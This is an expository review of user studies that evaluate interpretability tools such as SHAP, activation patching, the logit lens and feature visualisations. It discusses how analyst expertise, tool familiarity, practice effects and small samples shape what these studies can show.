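# Analyst expertise, tool familiarity and learning effects in user studies of interpretability tools

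## What a user study of an interpretability tool measures

Interpretability is the effort to work out what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. An interpretability tool is a method, usually packaged as software, that provides information about a model beyond its ordinary output. A fraud investigator might use one to see why a model scored a payment as risky, or a safety researcher might use one to look for hidden behavior in a chatbot. User studies test whether these tools help by comparing how well people do a task with and without them. The results depend partly on the tool and partly on the people using it, and much of the difficulty in interpreting these studies is separating the two effects.

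Four kinds of tool come up often. Feature attribution methods, such as the widely used SHAP, score each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered a prediction. The logit lens converts the numbers a language model has computed partway through its layers into words, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label.

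*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of patching from the browser tool of that name. When a sentence asks for the city where the Colosseum stands, the model completes it with "Rome". The user then copies in the state that the model computed at the word "Tower" in a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers "Paris" instead. SHAP, an attribution method, offers nothing comparable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution methods show which inputs matter but not how the model processes them.

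### The basic study

A study needs analysts, the people (or, in some recent work, AI agents) who use the tool. It also needs a target model for them to investigate or work with, a task whose answers the researchers can check, and a comparison condition in which analysts work without the tool or with a different one.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, ran a study with all of these parts. The analysts were three professional fraud reviewers. The target model was already in use at an online merchant to score transactions for fraud risk. The task was to approve, reject or escalate past transactions, mostly ones with middling scores, and the researchers knew which had been fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They first saw only the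 transaction data, then the data and the model's score. In the other five conditions, they also saw an explanation listing six features and their weights. Three of these five used the attribution methods TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), TreeInterpreter and LIME. The other two used placebo explanations built from random features or from irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Mean time per decision | Revenue lost to errors |
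|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and random explanation | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

TreeSHAP gave no accuracy gain over the data plus the score, which is the comparison that isolates the explanation, and each decision took 16 seconds longer. Its apparent benefit over the data alone, about 5 points of accuracy and 12 seconds saved per decision, came from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise an earlier experiment for failing to isolate the explanation. In that experiment, anaesthetists used a system with SHAP explanations to anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery. It compared doctors using the whole system with doctors using none of it, so it provides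 no evidence about the explanations themselves.

A study also needs tasks with checkable answers. The fraud analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, and 36% when they also saw LIME explanations. Neither their accuracy nor the revenue figure improved significantly. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have reported that LIME worked.

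### Real users and stand-ins

The standard way of sorting such studies comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In what they call application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, or something close to it: doctors make diagnoses, fraud analysts review transactions. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that is meant to keep the essence of the real one. A common choice is forward simulation, where the participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. (Their scheme has a third category, functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses a formal measure of explanation quality and no people at all.)

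Experts are scarce and their time is expensive, while a crowdsourcing platform can quickly supply hundreds of participants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) kept 316 valid responses from workers on the platform Prolific for its experiment on a credit-limit application. Of these participants, 71% rated their familiarity with AI systems as below moderate, and 81% gave the same rating for the process of applying for a credit limit. A sample like this can show whether ordinary people read an explanation correctly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a bank's risk staff would do with it.

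Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation, a simplified task, did not predict whether the explanations helped people with an actual task. Expert and crowd studies usually differ in their tasks as well as their analysts, so when their results disagree, expertise is only one possible reason.

### Tool value and three kinds of experience

All these studies aim to measure tool value, the difference in task performance between working with a tool and working without it (or with another tool). For explanations, Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability without it. They define a parallel measure for finding and fixing errors. They also warn that expertise can confound the result, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability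 researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

A tool's value is the difference between how well an analyst performs with it and without it, and the analyst's experience can affect both. An expert may do so well without the tool that it can add little, while a novice has much to gain but may not understand what the tool displays. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, and three kinds of experience are involved.

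General skill is what an analyst knows about machine learning and interpretability before the study starts. Before designing their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a logit-lens workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students. Ten of them rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, the usual format for logit-lens results, and several asked for a more direct display. An interpretability researcher would have learned more from the same heatmaps.

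Tool familiarity is how much an analyst has practised with a particular tool. It can take longer to acquire than a typical study session allows. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) write in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, that security analysts can need a full day to get used to even a simple tool that plots errors and lists the most anomalous items. A one-hour test of such a tool would measure its value to people who are still learning to use it.

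Model familiarity is what an analyst already knows about how the target model behaves. Someone who has worked with a model for months may know where it tends to fail without using any tool, and this raises the score in the comparison condition.

The three do not have to go together. A machine-learning professor can have much general skill and no practice with the tool under test. The fraud reviewers were closer to the opposite case, since they already knew the reviewing system and all three reviewers had taken part in an earlier experiment with the same explanation methods. They also knew about fraud, which is separate from the three. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report domain, AI and data-analysis expertise separately, using objective indicators as well as self-ratings, and that they repeat existing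 studies with different groups of people.

### Who uses which tool, and in what order

In a between-subject design, each analyst uses one tool and the researchers compare the groups. Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens this way, with 32 non-experts using it and 29 others using Transformer Explainer, an interactive page that teaches how language models are built. One group may be more skilled than the other, and this weakness of the design is serious when the groups are small.

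In a within-subject design, each analyst uses every tool, and the researchers compare each person with themselves. This removes most of the effect of skill differences between analysts, but the order in which they use the tools can affect the results. A practice effect is a change in performance caused by doing earlier tasks, regardless of the tool used. Carryover is an effect of the first tool on performance with the next one, as when an analyst learns something about the model with the first tool and still remembers it while using the next.

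The fraud study was within-subject, and its three analysts went through the stages in the same order: data, then score, then explanations. Practice could therefore account for some of the 28 seconds that the model's score appeared to save, although the analysts were professionals who had done the job before. Practice is a poor explanation for the slowdown in the explanation stage, because the analysts had practiced even more by then. Within that stage, they were slower with TreeSHAP, which came first, than with random explanations, which came near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations by that point, which would be a carryover effect. Researchers can reduce such order effects by giving different analysts different orders, as crossover studies do.

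### Why a tool has no single value

Suppose a tool raises novices' accuracy by 15 percentage points and lowers experts' accuracy by 5, perhaps because it distracts them from a method that already works. (These numbers are invented.) A study with equal numbers of novices and experts would find an average gain of 5 points (half of 15 minus half of 5). If experts made up 80% of the sample, the study would find an average loss of 1 point (20% of 15 minus 80% of 5). At 75% experts, the gains and losses would cancel, and the tool would appear to have no effect.

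The tool, task and target model are the same in each study, and each average is correct for the people who took part. But a reader who sees only the averages would conclude that the studies contradict each other. The tool has a strong effect on everybody, yet a reader who saw only the 75% study would conclude that it is useless. The same arithmetic applies when a study mixes practised and unpractised users, or people who know the target model and people who don't.

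If a study reports results separately for novices and experts, readers can recalculate the average for a different mix of the two. But studies often don't even report how experienced their participants were. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found that only 34 reported what participants knew about AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies in that field did not assess this knowledge.

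### How much evidence there is

User studies are rare. Nadeem and colleagues selected 75 computer-security papers from more than 300 and found user studies in 14% of the literature they reviewed. Those studies had a median of 8 participants.

A more recent count covers machine learning as a whole. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability and interpretability papers from six major conferences held between 2023 and 2025. About 11% claimed to include a user study, with a range of 8.6% to 11.4% across those conferences. The share was higher, at 19 to 20%, in smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a computational-linguistics conference in 2025. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 88% of 25 checks, so the figures are approximate. They also include claimed user studies that had no comparison condition.

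Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower share, 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is best read as a lower bound, because they examined only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed any paper that mentioned its user study only in the body. They calculate that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%. The evaluations they found varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants, and many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they found the method explainable.

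The studies that exist are often small. The healthcare review found an average of 34.5 users per study, but 51% of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Across the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, samples ranged from 3 to 680 people, and a few very large studies pulled the mean up to 95. The power calculation in *Explanation Navigator* found that about 53 people per condition were needed for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A study with 8 participants can partly compensate by having each of them do many tasks, as the fraud reviewers did. Hundreds of decisions per person give a good estimate of how a tool affects those people, but very little information about how much the effect varies from one analyst to another, which is almost impossible to estimate with three analysts.

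There is also much more evidence about feature attribution than about tools that look inside a model, for which there is very little. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 user studies from 52 publications on saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost everything known about how users read interpretability output comes from methods that don't look inside the model, mostly attribution, and mostly from applications outside language models. Their own comparison of two tools, with 61 participants, was inconclusive about how much the participants had learned. They report neither an advantage for PatchLens nor evidence that the two tools were equally good.

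## Studies that compare novices with experts on the same tool

Giving novices and experts the same tool and task is a direct way to find out whether expertise changes what people get from the tool. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) did this with SHAP and 23 data scientists, classing 12 as experts and 11 as novices.

### Novice and expert data scientists with SHAP

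Each analyst worked alone in a video session that lasted 68 minutes on average. They used a notebook (a web page of runnable code) containing records of Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who survived from details such as age, sex, ticket class and fare. The model was an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees and is hard to follow by reading it. SHAP charts showed which features mattered most overall, how a feature's contribution changed with its value, and what raised or lowered the prediction for a single passenger. A table showed counterfactuals, which are similar passengers for whom a small change in the data would have flipped the prediction. A tutorial explained the charts with examples from another dataset, so that nobody saw the test material in advance.

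The analysts explored the notebook while thinking aloud and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions using SHAP or any other method. The questions covered what a chart showed, how a prediction would change if a passenger's details changed, and why the model had got a case wrong.

Novices averaged 80.9% (standard deviation 16.4) and experts 74.2% (standard deviation 17.3). Each person answered ten questions, so both groups gave 89 correct answers, out of 110 for the novices and 120 for the experts. Naqvi and colleagues write that the novices performed better, which is true of these 23 people. For novices and experts in general, the 95% interval around the 6.7-point gap runs from roughly −8 to +21 points, which includes zero. The standard error is √(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12), or about 7.0 points, and for groups this small the interval extends 2.08 standard errors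 on either side.

The data are consistent with anything from an 8-point advantage for experts to a 21-point advantage for novices. Reliably detecting a true gap of 6.7 points would take about 100 people per group. The data do make it unlikely that experts are far ahead on this task, say by 20 points, though many people would have guessed that they are.

Even a precise estimate of the gap between experts and novices would not show how much SHAP helped either group, because everyone had it. Perhaps the experts would have scored 74% without it and the novices 50%, or perhaps SHAP helped both groups equally. Measuring its benefit is also difficult because several questions were about the charts themselves, and nobody could answer those without seeing the charts.

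### What the two groups did with the charts

The recordings are more informative than the scores. Novices went through the charts one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, memorised details and returned to the same charts before answering. Experts tended to study one representative chart and skim the similar ones. Although they read the SHAP charts differently, both groups spent just under a third of the session on them. Novices spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, against 8.7% for the experts.

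Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to these habits, saying that close reading helped the novices recall the charts better. This is a plausible interpretation of the recordings, but they did not test it separately.

Experts usually began with the data. They asked what the prediction was for, formed hypotheses (one wondered whether a passenger's cabin was related to ticket class) and wrote code to check them. They used SHAP later, as one more check on ideas they already had. When they could not work out how SHAP had calculated a value, many dropped it and went back to methods they knew. Several also saw signs in the SHAP charts that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, and took this as a reason to distrust the charts. Only two experts recognised that the problem was in the data and the model, and that SHAP had helped them see it.

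Novices made the opposite mistake and treated SHAP as the truth about the data. One misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, when in fact women were, and then took a single prediction as confirmation. But the SHAP charts in this study were genuine, so a novice who read them correctly and believed everything in them would have lost few points. The study's ten questions could therefore hardly measure the harm done by the over-reliance that Naqvi and colleagues describe.

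Novices preferred simple bar charts and called the denser charts cluttered or confusing. Experts found the bar charts too simple and relied on the denser ones, including the counterfactual table. A designer who tested the tool only on novices might well remove the parts that experts found most useful.

Three researchers coded the transcripts before they reintroduced the expert and novice labels, which reduces the risk that they saw what they expected to see. Some risk remains because a transcript can reveal the label, for example when a participant describes years of industry work. The sample is also small, but the pattern recurs through many parts of the sessions and does not depend on the 6.7 points.

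### More experience, less trust

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tampered with both the data and the explanations, which makes it possible to check the harm of trusting too much. They first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves can serve as the explanation. The target models used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

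The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. All 11 participants had received a printed tutorial, but only four noticed the spike. One of those who missed it wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one person noticed that three differently worded categories all meant federal employees. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues that the exercise covered, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

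Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again assigning each to SHAP or the GAM at random. About half saw genuine explanations, and the rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged versions had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Few people in either group understood the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in the chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% in the chart of overall importance.

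People who had used machine learning for longer, or whose jobs involved more of it, read the charts more accurately. In a regression, measures of experience and familiarity accounted for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. People with more experience were also less confident that the explanations and the models were reasonable, and rated the models as less ready to deploy.

Kaur and colleagues write that the bias towards deployment persisted even with nonsensical explanations, but less so among experienced data scientists. The evidence for this difference is weaker than their wording suggests. They call the correlations between experience and confidence strong, but these are only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the models, so experience explains about 3% and 7% of the variation. The analyses were also exploratory and not preregistered. The correlations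 pool all 197 people, including the 100 who saw genuine explanations, so they suggest that experienced people are somewhat harder to convince in general. To show that experience helps people tell a bad explanation from a good one, the researchers would have had to compare the effect of the rearranged names at different levels of experience.

Participants with more experience were not always more suspicious of the explanations. One with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged explanations, while another with two months was worried by the spike in the late thirties.

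The two studies' results on accuracy are mostly compatible, although experience went with better chart reading in the survey and slightly lower scores in the Titanic sessions. The Titanic interval includes a modest lead for experts, and the survey had more than eight times as many people, so the survey deserves more weight on whether people read a chart correctly. The studies agree on trust, even though interviews and a survey are quite different kinds of evidence.

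### When trust pays

Whether a trusting novice scores higher than a sceptical expert depends partly on how often the tool is right. In an invented example, a novice accepts 95% of the tool's correct suggestions and 95% of its wrong ones. An expert accepts 80% of the correct suggestions and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Both answer correctly when they accept a correct suggestion or reject a wrong one, and incorrectly otherwise.

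| Share of the tool's suggestions that are correct | Novice's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 60% | 59% | 72% |

The novice and the expert score equally when the tool is right about 79% of the time. The expert is better at judging when to doubt the tool, but above that accuracy the doubt does more harm than good, and the novice scores higher.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in AI-assisted tutoring decisions, though the parallel is loose because the study concerns advice on what to decide, whereas SHAP explains a model's prediction. Novices were more inclined to follow the AI's suggestions, which gave them higher overall accuracy but also made them more likely to go along when the AI was wrong. Comparisons that use only faithful explanations will therefore tend to make novices look more capable than they are. To find out which group can use a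 tool safely, researchers need to include some wrong explanations.

### Lay people and experts with feature visualisations

Research on image-recognition networks provides the best comparison of lay people and experts using a tool that, unlike SHAP, looks inside a model. These networks contain thousands of units, each responding more strongly to some images than to others. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until one chosen unit responds very strongly. The synthetic picture is supposed to show what the unit responds to. A much simpler method is to collect the real photographs to which the unit responds most.

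Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared novices with experts in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw synthetic or natural reference images for one unit of a convolutional network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. In a first experiment, ten people with expertise in these networks got 82% right with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

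The second experiment added lay people, testing 13 of them alongside 10 experts. The researchers knew of no earlier evaluation of explanation methods that had compared the two groups. They expected experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). When participants saw nine images of each extreme, the two groups combined got 91% right with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones.

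The lack of a difference is, by itself, weak evidence that experts and lay people perform equally. With groups of 10 and 13, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, almost the same as in the Titanic study. This comparison could therefore have missed a sizeable advantage for experts.

The experiment gives better evidence on a related question, whether the advantage of natural over synthetic images depends on expertise. Every participant used both kinds of image, so the researchers could measure this advantage within each person. They found no sign that it differed between experts and lay people (p = 0.53). A calculation from their test statistics indicates that any difference was probably not much more than a third of the average advantage. The comparison of these two tools therefore came out much the same for lay people and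 experts in the laboratory.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked which version would activate the unit more. The study ran on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 people in each of five conditions. They justified using crowd workers partly by the earlier finding that experts had no significant advantage.

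| Reference images | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66–67% |

The experts this time were the paper's two first authors, who did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd. Two people are too few to represent experts in general, but their scores are useful as an upper bound because they had designed the task, were certainly paying attention and saw the same images several times. If even they did only slightly better, lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason for the crowd's low scores. The reference images didn't help much with this question. Always choosing the version that left the main object uncovered was correct 63% of the time, without any reference images.

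Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original task with 260 crowd workers, who got 84% right with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones. The ranking was the same as in the laboratory, but the advantage of natural images was about twice as large as among the ten experts of the first experiment. A crowd study may therefore rank methods correctly but misjudge the size of the difference between them. Expertise is only one possible cause of the larger gap, because the crowd workers were also at home, did far fewer trials and each saw only one kind of image.

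Other researchers have since recruited non-specialists for related tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 191 people from Prolific. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialised knowledge judged whether features from a sparse autoencoder were interpretable, using the same procedure as the paper's authors. This was meant to reduce author bias, which is a good reason to prefer outsiders. But the students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to a question with no checkable answer, so their ratings cannot show whether they understood a feature correctly.

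### Why expertise mattered so little there

The task was mostly visual matching. Participants looked for a shared colour, texture, shape or object, then chose the photograph that had more of it. Almost everyone has a lifetime of practice at this, so a course on neural networks helps little.

The researchers also removed the parts of the task that would have needed training. They told lay participants that the references were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which new image the program would also favour. In the laboratory, the first author explained the task in person until each participant understood it. Everyone did practice trials and was told after each answer whether it was right. Lay participants in particular said this feedback helped them find new strategies. These choices are sensible for measuring how much usable information the images contain, but they also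 shrink any gap between experts and lay people before the main trials begin.

Experts qualified by being familiar with this type of network, and most also knew of feature visualisation, but a person can know both without knowing what a randomly chosen unit responds to. When the researchers split the experts by how well they knew feature visualisation, they found no consistent trend. With synthetic images, experts who knew it better scored lower in the first experiment and higher in the second. Some subgroups had only one member.

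Task difficulty also affects how much experts can outperform novices. At 91% accuracy with natural images, experts have little room to do better, and when the images contain little relevant information, expertise is of little help. A pilot for *Sparks of Explainability* was an extreme case of the first problem, because with one way of placing the patches, even people in the control condition were right 83% of the time.

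*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks of different sizes using psychophysical experiments, and argues that this approach is close to how researchers apply interpretability in practice. That fairly describes one step, in which a researcher looks at images for a unit and forms an idea of what it responds to. Much of the remaining work is deciding which units to examine, noticing that an explanation looks wrong and choosing another method to check it. Novices and experts behaved very differently in the Titanic sessions, which left those decisions to the analysts, whereas the visualisation experiments made them in advance. The results of the visualisation experiments therefore support using lay people to compare two sets of images, but give little reason to expect a lay person to investigate a model as well as an expert would.

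### Who counts as an expert

All these comparisons depend on correctly sorting people into novices and experts, and researchers have no standard way to do it. Job titles are easy to collect but not very reliable. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) recruited participants by role to get a range of expertise, but calls role a coarse measure, since a software engineer may spend most of the day analysing data. It compared participants using their scores on a survey taken before the task.

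| Study | Who counted as more expert | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Naqvi and colleagues | Data scientists with 67% or more on an AI literacy test | Test score, corrected after an interview |
| Kaur and colleagues | No cut-off | Self-reported experience with machine learning |
| Borowski and colleagues | People familiar with convolutional networks | Background |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Two of the researchers | They had designed the task |
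| *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* | People with higher scores for expertise in the field | Survey before the task |

An "expert" in one study might be a novice in another. In the Titanic study, half of the experts had less than 18 months of job experience, and nobody in either group was older than 30. The result therefore provides little evidence about people who have built models for 15 years.

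Most studies measure expertise only by asking users to rate their own knowledge, according to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Naqvi and colleagues tried a published self-report questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, in their first round of recruitment, but dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly and it could not separate experts from novices. Their participant table lists a self-rating of machine-learning knowledge and a test score for each of the 23 people who completed the study. The correlation between the two is only about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. One participant who rated their knowledge at 6 out of 7 scored 55%, while another who rated theirs at 3 scored 74%.

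Testing people is better in principle. Naqvi and colleagues used a validated scale of 31 multiple-choice questions, advertised the study on Reddit and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores. But most of the people they interviewed lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the whole round. They recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and personal networks, and asked participants to keep their cameras on. They received 290 responses, of which 108 met the criteria and 23 led to a completed session.

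Scores on an unsupervised multiple-choice screening test now partly depend on whether the participant used a chatbot. Common quality checks don't address this. Zimmermann and colleagues, for instance, excluded crowd workers who rushed, always chose the same side or failed obvious questions. These checks catch inattention, but a participant who patiently copies questions into a chatbot would pass them. Participants can also use a chatbot for the study's task, which affects the results. Interviews catch more chatbot use, but they take more staff time, which makes a study with hundreds of participants much harder to run.

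Even when participants answer honestly, their scores may not reflect the relevant expertise. The 31 questions cover topics such as recognising AI, ethics and data literacy, and a person could do well on them without ever having built a model. Naqvi and colleagues therefore reclassified people before the task if their interviews did not fit their scores. They describe such cases as rare, but in their participant table, seven of the 11 novices had scored above the 67% threshold for experts, and one of the 12 experts had scored 45%. Sorting by the test alone would have produced 18 experts and 5 novices.

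The corrections may well have been right, since a conversation about someone's work can reveal a lot that a quiz misses, but they make the grouping depend largely on the researchers' judgement. One of the novices had 40 months of job experience, rated his familiarity with interpretability tools at 6 out of 7 and had tied for the highest test score in the study. With groups this small, reclassifying a few such people could change which group does better.

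### What comes bundled with expertise

Even if researchers could sort participants perfectly into novices and experts, they could not assign expertise at random the way they can assign a tool. People become experts over years, and by the time they join a study they differ from novices in other ways too.

| | Experts (12) | Novices (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| Median job experience | 16.5 months | 5 months |
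| PhD listed as education | 4 | 1 |
| Women | 1 | 6 |
| Mean familiarity with interpretability tools (1–7) | 4.3 | 2.7 |

These figures, calculated from the participant table in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show that many factors other than general skill could explain the differences between novices and experts. Tool familiarity is perhaps the most troublesome. Experts said they skimmed the charts because they already knew SHAP or similar output, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of general skill.

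The experts' habits also make the result hard to interpret. They had workflows that served them well in their jobs, and a session of about an hour gave them little reason to change. They may have made little use of SHAP because they had good reason to think it added nothing, or because familiar methods were more convenient. To tell which, a study would have to show what they missed by ignoring it.

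Novices and experts can also differ in motivation, especially when the novices are crowd workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* examined conflicting findings on automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement. Five of the nine studies that found this bias had used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The four that did not find it had all given domain experts a task that fitted their work. Expertise might explain the difference, but so might the experts' interest in the answer and the crowd workers' incentive to finish quickly.

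Large samples make it possible to partly separate the effects of general expertise and tool familiarity. The survey by Kaur and colleagues included machine-learning experience and familiarity with the tool as separate predictors of accuracy. Experience and daily involvement with machine learning were significant, while familiarity with SHAP or the GAM was not. This is modest evidence that general skill matters for reading charts, independently of tool familiarity. However, participants rated their own familiarity, and a poor measure could hide a real effect.

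A stronger design would recruit novices and experts and randomly assign the tool within each group. Comparing analysts with and without the tool would then give a sound estimate of its value for each group. If the two estimates differed, the reason could still be skill, age, habit or earlier practice. Practice is the easiest of these to test experimentally, because researchers can randomly assign some people more of it.

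## Studies of training time and repeated use

Few researchers have randomly assigned practice with an interpretability tool. In most studies, every participant gets the same short introduction and a single session. How well results from that session predict the tool's later value depends on how fast people improve and how good they eventually get.

Lincroft and colleagues observed beginners using PatchLens, a browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching, at several stages of its development. They ran a workshop, a pilot and then a controlled study, which is rare for tools that inspect a model's internals.

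### Beginners with PatchLens

The workshop took place before PatchLens existed. The thirteen philosophy students followed a notebook tutorial on the logit lens, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of something interesting. One student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw that several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

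The same student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from this. Another student generated more charts than they could read. After one tutorial, the students could run the method on a single prompt but struggled to design a larger experiment, and having to chain together Python commands made this harder.

The workshop also showed a problem with using confidence to judge training. The students who had been most confident at the start became less confident that they could explain how a language model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, since the same students were making competent observations. If they are right, a drop in confidence can be a sign of learning.

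In the pilot, ten philosophy students from a later cohort spent two hours with the first complete version of PatchLens, after a short introduction from an instructor. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is the benchmark for acceptable usability. The mean was 51.9, with individual scores from 32.5 to 75. The students could not navigate the tool without outside guidance, so the researchers built a walkthrough into it. More practice would have helped with navigation, but it would not have fixed a bug in how PatchLens handled spaces at the end of a prompt, which produced misleading output and made two students lose confidence in the tool.

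For the controlled study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people from Prolific who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. They analysed the results of 61 people. The median session lasted 54 minutes, including the questionnaires. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work, such as what text a chatbot's model receives as input and whether it looks up its answers.

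| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean knowledge score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned that early difficulty eased with use | 19% | 3% |

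On the 13-question test, PatchLens users scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The interval includes zero, so the study did not establish that either tool taught more. It also did not establish that they taught equally well. To show that, researchers would need the whole interval to lie within a range of differences they considered unimportant, such as −1 to 1, but it extends to an advantage of almost three questions for Transformer Explainer. With 61 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. The interval does exclude a large PatchLens advantage, because its upper end is about a third of a question.

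Even the estimate of 1.22 depends on which questions and participants are included. One question had four answer options that all referred to the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Dropping that question reduces the gap to 0.91 questions out of 12. Adding back six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to get into the study, reduces the original gap to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI.

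The researchers did not test participants' knowledge before the session, to save time and avoid alerting them to the material. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair on average, but nobody can tell how much either group learned. Someone who got 8 questions right may have known 7 of the answers already, and 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week. A pre-test would also have made the comparison more precise. If its scores had correlated at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them would have narrowed the interval by about 29% (1 − √(1 − 0.7²)).

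Two other features of the study limit what it shows about the value of the tools. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't estimate how PatchLens compares with no tool. The questions were also about language models in general, so a person could do well on them without being able to use activation patching to investigate a particular model, or do badly despite being able to.

The difference in prompts was much clearer, with PatchLens users writing 78 distinct prompts from scratch and Transformer Explainer users writing one. PatchLens displays nothing until the user enters a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that users try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example loaded. But both tools accept any text, and PatchLens users often took a question from the tutorial and changed its content. After seeing examples about landmarks, one typed "the capital of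 australia is". Lincroft and colleagues conclude that exploration depends on what a tool has taught people to ask. Their results are consistent with this but cannot separate the tutorial's effect from the tool's. Giving some PatchLens users the tutorial and others only the interface could separate the two.

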